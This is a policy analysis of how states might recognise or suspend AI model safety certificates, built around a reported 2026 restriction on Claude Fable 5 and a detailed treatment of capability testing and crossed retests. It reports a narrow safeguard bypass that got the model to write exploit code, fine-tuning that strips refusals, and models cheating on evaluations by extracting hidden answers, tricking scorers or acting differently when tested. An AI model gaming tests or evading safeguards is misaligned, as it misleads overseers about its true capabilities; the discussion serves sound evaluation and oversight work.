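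B must give its reasons by 17 August, fifteen days after the order. It can publish the version number, the kind of harm and the length of the restriction, and send A, in confidence, the prompts that produced the dangerous answers. The 1998 agreement already forbids either side from disclosing information it receives from the other about an ongoing investigation.

If B asked A's institute on 2 August to test the model again, the institute would have fifteen days under the medicines annex to confirm whether it would do so. If it declined, B could run the test itself and A could join. The annex allows thirty days for handing over existing documents, so A's original test records might not arrive until 1 September, halfway through the restriction. Thirty days may be reasonable for factory inspections, but an AI institute's logs should already be digital, so A and B could agree on five days instead.

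The order lapses on 1 October unless B renews it, and by then B should have better evidence than it had in August. If a different developer in A receives a certificate for an unrelated model in September, it can sell that model in B as usual.

### The Fable 5 case

In June 2026, the government of a developer's own country imposed an emergency restriction on a tested model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released the same underlying model, under the name Claude Mythos 5 and with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders. Fable 5 had classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

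According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the British government's AI Security Institute, private organizations and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the release, but that claim comes from one anonymous source on one side of the dispute.

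Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets a user treat the model as if it had no safeguards. But the British institute had made progress towards one in a brief testing window, and Anthropic added that it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. Readers of the announcement would have expected somebody to find at least a narrow bypass before long.

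Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to stop access to both models by any foreign national, in any country, including its own foreign employees.

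Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. By 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived, requests to either model returned an error message, according to AI Central's *Grounded*.

#### The two accounts of the bypass

Lutnick's letter cited foreign espionage as the danger. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also includes the account of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after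 the company refused.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. It amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws, and the flaws it found were minor and already known. The company also complained that the letter contained no technical details and that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

To assess uplift, Anthropic then checked whether other models had the same capabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. These results suggest that the bypass gave attackers almost no uplift.

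That is a strong answer to Amazon's examples, but it doesn't cover everything the same technique might have produced on other code. Anthropic was also testing its own product. As Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes, the government didn't publicize the order, its reasons or its legal basis when it acted, so outsiders could examine only one side's evidence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

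Nobody had agreed in advance how serious a bypass must be before a government acts. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily people can find the technique. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. A relying state could use a scale like this to set the length and scope of a restriction, but it would want a say in the scoring because the companies drafting the scale sell the models.

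#### Legal doubts

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security notes that the department has used such notices fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but had never issued one this broad.

Lawyers doubted whether using a chatbot is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user abroad receives answers to questions, but not the model's weights or code. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But the department had written in 2016 that potential access isn't a release, and it had classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The letter also cited a regulation on military intelligence users from a short list of countries, but the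 letter applied to foreigners from every country.

The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a huge number of another model's answers. If enough answers amount to a copy, giving access to the model starts to look like transferring the technology. Harvard Law Review finds this argument unpersuasive because export rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude software in machine-readable form, even though a skilled engineer can, with effort, reconstruct the original code from it.

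Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis was at least plausible. He considers the weights the clearest case of a controlled technology, and some dangerous answers might also count. But a control on weights wouldn't have reached ordinary users, because the weights never left Anthropic's servers. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

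On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued, and a week later the government lifted the controls. B can avoid having to decide whether a chat is an export if its law gives the regulator power over making a model available to people in B, as the EU's does.

#### How the models came back

Access returned in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to named organizations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could approve its users.

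The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments.

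Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is true of the old safeguards, the finding fits poorly with an order that had taken the model away from everyone for more than two weeks.

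#### The European reaction

The order gave allies no exemption. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the British government asked for one and was told there was "zero chance". It lists NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the bodies that lost access, though it says ENISA's access had been under discussion days earlier. The EU had to negotiate with the White House over a product it would normally have discussed with the company.

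European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" (The Decoder, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). Henna Virkkunen, who is in charge of the Commission's digital policy, said that Europe is an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*).

National politicians from rival camps called for Europe to build up its own AI, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands (Shamir, *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, 2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that unpredictable American policy confuses markets and is bad for investors.

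#### Why Fable 5 is an imperfect precedent

The United States was restricting a domestic company whose models its own officials had helped to test, so its position was closer to A's than to B's in the invented case. Its order could reach users everywhere because Anthropic had to obey it. B could give the same developer orders about service in B, but elsewhere it would have to rely on persuasion or on A.

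The concern about Fable 5 was also a cyber one. Anthropic could run Amazon's examples through other models and have an answer within two weeks, and it could fix the problem by blocking one technique. Checking whether a model helps people make a toxin takes much longer. If B waited for that answer before lifting its restriction, the model could be unavailable for far longer than Fable 5 was.

No recognition agreement applied, so Britain had no right to notice or reasons and had to ask for an exemption as a favour. Under a clause like Article 15(2) that also covered exports, the United States would have owed its partners an explanation by 27 June, the day after it began to ease the order. Neither country had issued a certificate that another state was bound to accept, so the case can't show how a government would react if one were refused.

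The order is a partial precedent for suspending recognition because it shows that a government can restrict a tested model without blaming the people who tested it. The reported reasons for the order were the bypass and the risk of foreign military use, not the quality of the British institute's tests. The institute had found signs of weakness before the launch, so a bypass three days after it was consistent with the institute's work.

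### What a restriction can reach

Export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, according to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*. A hosted model has a similar chokepoint because it runs on the developer's servers and users reach it over the internet. The developer can turn it off, as Anthropic did in one evening.

Turning the model off in only one country is harder. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, and a developer that sorts them by location must rely on network and billing addresses. Someone in B can get around these checks by using a VPN and paying with the card of a friend abroad. Most people won't bother, but a person planning an attack might.

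B's order also doesn't bind people outside B. An attacker in a third country can still use the model against a hospital in B, while the hospital's own security staff have lost it. For cyberattacks, a restriction that applies only in B could therefore leave B less safe. B should try to get the developer to fix the model everywhere, and if it must restrict access at home, it should exempt vetted defenders, as Washington did on 26 June. A local restriction makes more sense for biological weapons because it stops fewer people from doing defensive work, but it still hinders only people in B.

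Restrictions take longer to reach copies outside the developer's own service. Anthropic also sells Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and an order that names only the developer might not cover such resellers. Some developers let a bank or a ministry run a licensed copy in its own data centre. If that copy isn't connected to the developer, B has to get the customer list and order each customer to stop using the model.

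A restriction also can't take back answers that people have already saved, but the developer's records may show who received them. Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. If B acted on 2 August against a developer with the same policy, the records would go back only to 3 July, and the oldest day of records would be deleted each day. B's first order should therefore tell the developer to preserve its records.

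The AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to recall a model. The provider can delete the weights from its own website, but not the copies people have already downloaded. As Rozenshtein explains, anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy. That copy works offline, its owner can share it, and further training can remove its refusals.

B can still make such a model less convenient to use. It can order websites and cloud companies in its territory to stop offering it, and forbid businesses to build it into their products. The model's need for computing power also gives B some control. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes, so holding it entirely in chip memory requires at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few novices own that much hardware. B can ask the companies that rent it out to refuse to run the model,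 though an organized group can rent the chips abroad.

Once a model's weights are in circulation, B may get more protection from screening synthetic DNA orders and repairing vulnerable networks than from banning the model. Nearly all of B's protection against a downloadable model has to come before the weights are published. Certification of a downloadable model should rest on tests with the safeguards off, because users can remove them. B also needs a right to object before release, since weights published in A are available in B the same day.

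## Why uplift is found after a model was certified

Before State B takes any step against State A's institute, it needs to know why its August result differs from A's certificate. Five explanations cover most cases, and more than one can be true.

| Explanation | What differs between March and August | Who is usually at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Poor testing | The quality of the two tests | The institute that tested badly |
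| New elicitation | The methods for bringing out what the model can do | Nobody, unless the institute should have allowed for better methods |
| Changed model | The model, its tools or its safeguards | The developer, if it didn't report the change |
| Changed measure | The rule for scoring the results | Both states, if their agreement left the rule open |
| Failed safeguards | Somebody has found a way past them | Usually the developer |

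### Poor testing

A tester who leaves a model's safeguards on can mistake a refusal for inability. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how Britain's AISI found this error in its own work. AISI gave nine models 71 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each, and examined the 6,390 logs. One model had refused in at least 30 percent of its attempts. It had typically submitted the refusal as its answer, so it counted as an ordinary failure. AISI called this "a serious fault in our results", because it couldn't tell whether the model could solve exercises it had never really attempted.

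The logs also contained less obvious problems. AISI had set the reasoning models to think at length before acting, but those from one developer hardly did so. Three models began writing long messages about why they couldn't go on, and used their tools less and less. AISI thought different prompts might have kept some of them working. AISI had also accidentally set up a cyber test that no model could solve.

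An institute can also miss uplift by testing a model too few times. If a model succeeds on 2 percent of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.98ᵏ, which is 18 percent for ten attempts and 98 percent for two hundred. An institute that made ten attempts would probably report that the model can't do the task. An attacker searching his own copy of a program for weaknesses can keep trying until an attempt works, but on a live network, each failed attempt might alert the defenders.

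Several small weaknesses in a test can add up to a large error. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers test AI, considers a test with nine parts, such as the model's tools and its reasoning setting. If each part brings out 95 percent of what it could, multiplying the nine together leaves 63 percent of the model's capability, and at 90 percent each, 39 percent is left. The multiplication assumes that the shortfalls are independent, which the paper describes as a simplification, since strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. The paper's worked example comes to only 12 percent, but four of its factors also involve a change of model, so poor testing doesn't account for all of that loss. B may well find that A's institute made many small mistakes but no serious ones.

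Poorly qualified experts would be harder to detect, because a grader who overlooks a useful answer records it as a failure by the model, and it looks like any other failure. Even good experts can't judge every answer by reading it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a test called SPIKE-Bench, in which a model's refusals were a poor guide to the functional risk of the protein sequences it wrote. An institute that counted refusals without analysing the sequences could therefore miss the danger.

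B's institute may have run the faulty test. When CAISI, the American testing centre, searched its old logs, it found several cases in which models had obtained the solution to an exercise or had tricked the scoring program. Both make a model look more capable than it is, as does a test that resembles the model's training data. If the model passed B's August test by looking up the solution online, the result doesn't show that A's certificate was wrong. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, so even a careful test can give a misleading result.

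The best evidence of poor testing is therefore in both institutes' logs. CAISI notes that reading such logs can reveal cheating and basic faults in tools and tasks. A and B wouldn't have to invent a method for doing this. According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the American and British institutes have contributed to a joint paper on building software for it.

A's institute is at fault if its logs show that it skipped a step it had promised, or missed an error that a routine check would have caught. B should be more lenient if the institute found and reported the error itself, as AISI did with the refusals. If every admission led to suspension, institutes would have good reason to read their logs less closely.

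### New ways to bring out a capability

People can learn to do more with a model even when its weights stay the same. The largest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games unrelated to weapons. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the task to the model and controls what it can remember. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that Astra could reuse earlier work. The gap between the two headline scores, which came from different reasoning settings, hardly changes when the settings match. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7 percent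 with the first harness and 98.6 percent with the second. Even with reasoning effort set to none, it scored 96.7 percent with the second harness, higher than any result with the first, and the better runs also cost less.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported much the same effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI benefits from high scores, so its claim alone would be weak evidence, but ARC Prize then ran both harnesses on Astra. An institute that used only the Standard harness could have followed its instructions perfectly and still reported a weakness that largely disappeared with different software.

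More computing effort has a similar effect on hacking tests. AISI measures the length of the tasks a model can complete 80 percent of the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that this length rises from about 2 hours to 14 hours for the most advanced models when the limit on tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, rises from 2.5 million to 50 million. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

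Extra computing doesn't help on every task. On a benchmark of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. AISI suggests that more computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A model that advises on growing a virus usually gets no such feedback, so a low computing limit is a more convincing explanation for a missed cyberattack capability than for a missed biological one.

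Better harnesses can also make older and smaller models more dangerous. After Anthropic's Mythos showed what was possible, open-source developers built harnesses to get similar results from other models, according to Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026). A company in Prague used a much smaller and cheaper model to reproduce the few Anthropic cybersecurity capabilities that outsiders could verify. A sound certificate for one model can therefore become outdated because another developer releases a better model and people copy its methods.

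#### What fine-tuning can add

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for answering dangerous requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser and another on 264 hacking exercises.

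The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On written questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. Human experts scored about 20 percent, and the altered model scored higher. But the altered model scored below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

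The hacking version improved slightly, by less than the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. The original model had never refused the hacking exercises, and browsing seldom helped with them. In simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints.

Overall, the altered models were weaker than o3, which OpenAI already sold and had placed below its High threshold for both kinds of risk. That result helped OpenAI decide to publish the weights, so the company had an interest in it. Wallace and colleagues also admit that they may not have brought out everything the model could do. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) achieved a larger relative gain with a small open model. Training raised its first-attempt success rate on a set of hacking exercises from 2.0 to 7.7 percent.

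If B's institute fine-tunes a model and finds uplift, it should separate these sources of improvement before blaming A's institute. Much of the rise from zero on the biology questions comes from removing refusals. A test in March with safeguards off would probably have found that part without any new training on biology, so an institute that had promised such a test should explain why it missed it. But A's institute may have had no way to find the part that depends on new training data or a new technique.

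### A changed model

After an institute has tested a model, the developer may release a later checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved further into training. Wallace and colleagues tested a checkpoint from shortly before the release. They judged its capabilities similar to the final model's, but warned that their figures weren't exactly comparable with the published ones. The difference is harmless if the developer reports it and the two versions behave alike, but it becomes a problem if A's institute certifies one checkpoint and users receive another.

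Developers can also change what a model can do without changing its weights. Suppose A's institute tested a model without a browser and the developer added one in June. Users could then ask the model to find and combine recent laboratory papers. The harness gap on ARC-AGI-3 would count as a changed model if the developer built the better memory system into its product after certification, and as new elicitation if users could have built that system themselves in March. The version number on a certificate should therefore cover tools, memory and safeguards as well as weights.

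The developer is at fault if it didn't report a change that it had a duty to report. If it did report the change and A's institute let the certificate stand without checking, the institute is at fault. B can establish the facts from release records without judging the quality of the March test.

Changes by other people are harder to assign. Wallace and colleagues point to public "uncensored" versions of open models, from which somebody has removed the refusals. The original developer didn't make these versions and A's institute didn't test them, but anyone who certifies a downloadable model can expect them to appear. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI accepts that testing should include "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". By that standard, A's institute should have tried removing refusals, which is common and inexpensive,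 but it wouldn't have had to anticipate a stranger who spent a year collecting secret laboratory data.

### The same runs with a different score

Two institutes can have identical logs and still disagree. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take a human, that it could complete half the time. The model often cheated, which for METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated this estimate in three ways.

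| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If A and B had both set a threshold of 50 hours, A could have certified the model under the first rule and B could have rejected it under the second, without either making an arithmetic mistake. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it relied partly on other benchmarks to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

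The right rule for a cyberattack test isn't obvious. A model that breaks into the scoring program has shown hacking skill, and breaking the test's rules doesn't make that skill less useful to a criminal. But the bug may exist only in the test, in which case the model might fail against a bank. A and B should choose a rule before testing and also report the results under the alternatives. If they agreed on a rule and one state departed from it, that state is responsible for the dispute.

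People can also see a change that isn't real when they compare scores from different set-ups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9 percent was widely compared with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the older model's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, which is still a big improvement but a much smaller one. TNW admits that its own coverage made the same comparison. B's officials could easily make this mistake with a score from March and another from August.

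### Safeguards that fail

Bypassing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily reveal a capability that anybody missed. A's institute may have known in March that the model could design a toxin, but certified it because the safeguards stopped users from getting the design. When somebody defeats the safeguards in August, as Amazon's researchers did with a narrow technique on Fable 5, the institute's measurement of capability is still correct, but its judgment of the safeguards may be wrong or out of date.

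B should therefore check what A certified. If A certified that the model lacks the capability even with safeguards off, bypassing them should give an attacker little, and dangerous answers in August would suggest that A missed a capability or that the model has changed. If A certified the model only with its safeguards on, a bypass removes the basis for the certificate. AISI measures capability separately from safeguards by running its cyber tests with some safety filters disabled.

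No institute can honestly certify that safeguards will hold forever. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. But the effort needed to exploit them varies widely. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to defeat one model's safeguards as another's, though the two models were released only six months apart.

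If A's experts failed to break the safeguards after 50 hours and B's experts succeeded after 200, both reports can be true. A's certificate should therefore state how long its experts tried and what methods they used. The developer is normally responsible for repairing the safeguards because it built them. A's institute is at fault if it made only a token effort to break them, or if it treated the model's refusals as evidence that the model lacked the capability.

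### Should the institute have expected better methods?

A's institute might say that it used the best methods available in March and can't be blamed for missing a technique discovered in July. This is a good defence against a charge of negligence. A doctor who follows sound practice isn't careless just because a better scan comes out the following year. If B judged every test by later knowledge, no institute could keep its recognition, because almost every test will eventually look weak.

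AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that larger token budgets rarely changed the results of hacking tests in the past, because models got stuck early. That began to change with the models of November 2025. An institute that set a low token limit in October 2025 was therefore following reasonable practice, even if the limit later turned out to hide some of the model's capability.

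A's institute may also have been unable to learn about better methods. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that techniques for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be too sensitive to share. If B's intelligence service knew of such a technique in February and kept it secret, B would have weak grounds for calling A's institute incompetent for not using it.

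The reply is that overall progress is predictable, even when nobody can predict the next technique. Davidson and colleagues made this point in the title of a 2023 paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, so testers have had years to take it into account. People will use a model for months after the test, so a certificate that is accurate only on the day of issue is of little use to the state relying on it. On this view, the institute should certify a model only if it falls below the threshold by a margin large enough to cover foreseeable improvement.

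METR has already made a finding about future models, concluding that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to create two dangers, automated AI research and models copying themselves out of human control. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found that the new model fell within this conclusion, with no risk-critical changes to what it could access, its architecture or its training incentives. A weapons certificate could similarly cover incremental successors and list the changes that would end that coverage.

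#### How large a margin

AISI's March results offer one way to calculate a margin for hacking tests. Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. Let s be the model's score at the institute's largest budget, g the gain from each doubling, d the number of further doublings that attackers could afford during the life of the certificate, and T the threshold. The institute should certify the model only if

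s + g × d < T

Suppose the model scores 40 percent in the institute's test, each doubling of spending adds 3 points, and the threshold is 50 percent. If attackers could spend four times as much as the institute, that is two doublings (d = 2), so the expected score is 46 percent and the model passes. If they could spend sixteen times as much, d is 4, so the expected score is 52 percent and the model fails.

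A single attacker could easily afford the larger figure. An average run cost around 10 dollars with AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, so sixteen times the effort would cost about 160 dollars if the price rose in proportion. An institute running 71 exercises ten times each would pay about 7,100 dollars at the lower budget and 113,600 at the higher one. It might therefore test at the lower budget and estimate the results at the higher one, although AISI still lists forecasting from cheaper runs as an open problem.

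One objection is that no sensible margin would cover a jump like the one on ARC-AGI-3, where a change of harness added about 36 points at the same reasoning setting. If A's institute demanded a 36-point margin on every test, it would reject many models that give no uplift, and B's hospitals and software companies would lose them. A margin that suits one field also may not suit another, since extra computing helps with hacking exercises but hardly at all with health questions.

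A margin alone may not be enough. It can cover steady improvements, such as cheaper computing and more attempts, but an expiry date is what limits the damage from surprises. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that its own tests involved little effort to draw out what the models could do, and warns that judgments about thresholds may become obsolete within months. A six-month certificate with a modest margin would suit that pace better than a two-year certificate with a huge one.

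The institute should also justify its margin against what likely attackers could do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one company's promise to use prompting, fine-tuning and tools to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". The company doesn't show that this effort would match the effort an attacker might make. A's institute could make the same mistake if it lists all the right methods but uses too little of each.

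Whether A's institute was negligent then depends on what the two states had agreed. If the agreement required a margin and the institute left it out, B has a valid complaint about the institute's work. If the institute applied the margin and a new technique exceeded it, the certificate failed even though nobody was careless. If the agreement never mentioned a margin, B accepted certificates that covered only the methods known at the time, and it should ask for better terms before it accuses anyone.

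However, the institute's duties continue after it signs the certificate. Suppose A issued its certificate on 1 March 2026, after testing with a low token limit, and AISI published its findings on larger token budgets a few weeks later. A's institute couldn't have acted on those findings when it signed. But it could have repeated its hacking exercises that spring for a few thousand dollars, and it would need a good explanation for leaving the certificate unchanged until August.

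## Retesting to establish the cause

State B can tell several of these causes apart with a crossed retest, which runs two versions of the model under each of two protocols. The versions are the one A's institute certified on 1 March and the one on sale on 1 August. A protocol is everything the testers supply, such as the tasks, prompts, token limit and scoring rule. The retest uses A's protocol from March and B's from August.

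B starts with only two scores, A's from March and its own from August. Both the version and the protocol changed in between, so B can't tell from those scores which change caused the difference. The crossed retest produces four new scores, one for each combination of version and protocol, which B can compare with the score in A's original report.

### Reading the four scores

Suppose the two states have agreed that a model passes a set of hacking exercises if it succeeds in fewer than 20 of 100 runs. The table gives three invented sets of results, in successes per 100 runs.

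| Likely cause | Certified version, original protocol | Certified version, new protocol | Current version, original protocol | Current version, new protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New elicitation | 8 | 31 | 9 | 34 |
| Changed model | 4 | 6 | 27 | 30 |
| Poor testing (certificate reported 3) | 22 | 24 | 21 | 25 |

If new elicitation is the cause, the score jumps whenever B's protocol replaces A's and differs little between versions. The model could already do the exercises in March, but A's protocol didn't bring the ability out. Putting the March version back on sale wouldn't help B, because that version also fails under B's protocol.

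If the model has changed, its score depends on which version is tested. The March version passes under either protocol, so B could lift its restriction if the developer went back to that version.

If poor testing was the cause, all four scores are about the same, but none is close to the 3 on the certificate. If A's institute also made 100 runs, chance would produce a gap as large as that between 3 and 22 less than once in a thousand comparisons. Something probably went wrong in the March runs or in the way A's institute scored them. In the other two rows, the score on the certificate should be close to the score in the first column. If it isn't, A's institute may also have tested badly.

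B can put numbers on these patterns. Call the four scores a, b, c and d, in the order of the table:

protocol effect = [(b − a) + (d − c)] ÷ 2

version effect = [(c − a) + (d − b)] ÷ 2

interaction = (d − c) − (b − a)

The protocol effect and the version effect are called main effects. Each is the average change in the score when B switches one and keeps the other fixed. The interaction measures whether the new protocol raises one version's score more than the other's. In the new-elicitation case, the protocol effect is 24 points, the version effect 2 and the interaction 2. In the changed-model case they are 2.5, 23.5 and 1, and in the poor-testing case 3, 0 and 2.

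With 100 runs per combination, the 95 percent margin of error is about 8 points for a main effect and about 15 for the interaction. The figures of 24 and 23.5 points are too large to be noise, but the small ones could be. B would need four times as many runs to measure the interaction as precisely as the main effects.

### Mixed results

A retest may also find two causes. Suppose the scores are 5, 17, 16 and 28. The new protocol adds 12 points, the new version adds 11, and the two effects don't interact. Neither change alone would have taken the model past the threshold, so A and the developer could each truthfully say that the model would have passed without the other change.

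If the scores are instead 5, 7, 8 and 35, the main effects are 14.5 and 15.5, which look like two moderate causes, but the interaction is 25. Nearly all of the rise appears only when the current version is tested under the new protocol. This could happen if the developer added a browser in June and only B's protocol makes the model use it. B should look at the interaction first, because a large one makes the main effects misleading.

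B should decide before the first run whether a tool belongs to the version or to the protocol, since reclassifying it later would change which of the two appears responsible. All four sets of runs need the same scoring rule and safeguard settings, and graders shouldn't know which version wrote an answer. If the certificate depended on safeguards, B can repeat the four sets with safeguards off to see whether the model's underlying ability has changed. B should also mix the order of the runs so that a server fault doesn't affect only one set.

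According to AISI, the French evaluation institute, INESIA, recommends that evaluators with limited resources first decide which results would change the next step and then start with light tests. The lightest test for B is to rescore A's saved transcripts under the agreed rule, which requires no new runs. If the count rises from 3 to about 22, the original scoring explains the gap, and B can ask who departed from the rule.

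### How many runs are enough

Tests of long cyberattacks often use far fewer than 100 runs. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model finished a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* reported that a newer checkpoint of the model finished it in 6 of 10. Both versions could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Together, these results are close to half of a crossed retest, because they compare two versions under one protocol.

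Six successes in ten runs, compared with three in ten, is weak evidence of a better model. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.37. If the nine successes and eleven failures were written on twenty cards, shuffled and dealt into two piles of ten, the piles would differ by at least this much about 37 percent of the time. If a developer denied having changed its model, B couldn't prove otherwise from these runs alone.

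AISI didn't have to prove it, because it knew it had received a newer checkpoint. It also ran a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which the older checkpoint couldn't complete and the newer one completed in 3 of 10 attempts. If the older checkpoint also had ten attempts, the p-value for the difference is about 0.21. Combining the two attacks would lower it to about 0.07, which is suggestive but still above the usual 0.05 threshold.

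A p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that the checkpoints are equally good. If their true success rates were 30 and 60 percent, ten attempts each would give a significant result only about one time in eight. The formula for comparing two trials gives about 40 attempts each for an 80 percent chance of a significant result, or 160 for all four combinations. That many is practical for a computer-based test. For biological tasks that specialists must grade by hand, B might have to accept a less certain answer.

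B learns more from each run if it counts the steps completed, because the count distinguishes an attempt that fails at step 31 of 32 from one that fails at step 2. The older checkpoint completed 22 steps on average.

The exercises also have to be hard enough. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's narrower set every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. A better version couldn't have scored higher, so a retest on those six tasks would have found no version effect. Running one exercise 100 times also doesn't measure hacking in general, since the model may be unusually good at that exercise. AISI allows for this by resampling both the tasks and the runs when it calculates its margins of error.

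### What to keep from the day of certification

A name is not enough to identify the certified version. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that the name Mythos Preview refers to both an early internal checkpoint and a much stronger one from April. If A had certified "Mythos Preview", B couldn't have told from the certificate which one A meant.

B can run a full crossed retest only if somebody preserved the model and the test in March.

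| What to keep | Why a retest needs it | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, or a secure copy | To run the certified version again | Developer |
| Cryptographic hashes | To check that the stored files are the certified ones | Both institutes |
| System prompts and tools | To set the model up as it was in March | Developer and A's institute |
| Safeguard settings | To reproduce the same refusals and blocks | Developer and A's institute |
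| Transcripts | To see what happened in each run | A's institute |
| Scoring rules | To score old and new runs alike | Both institutes |

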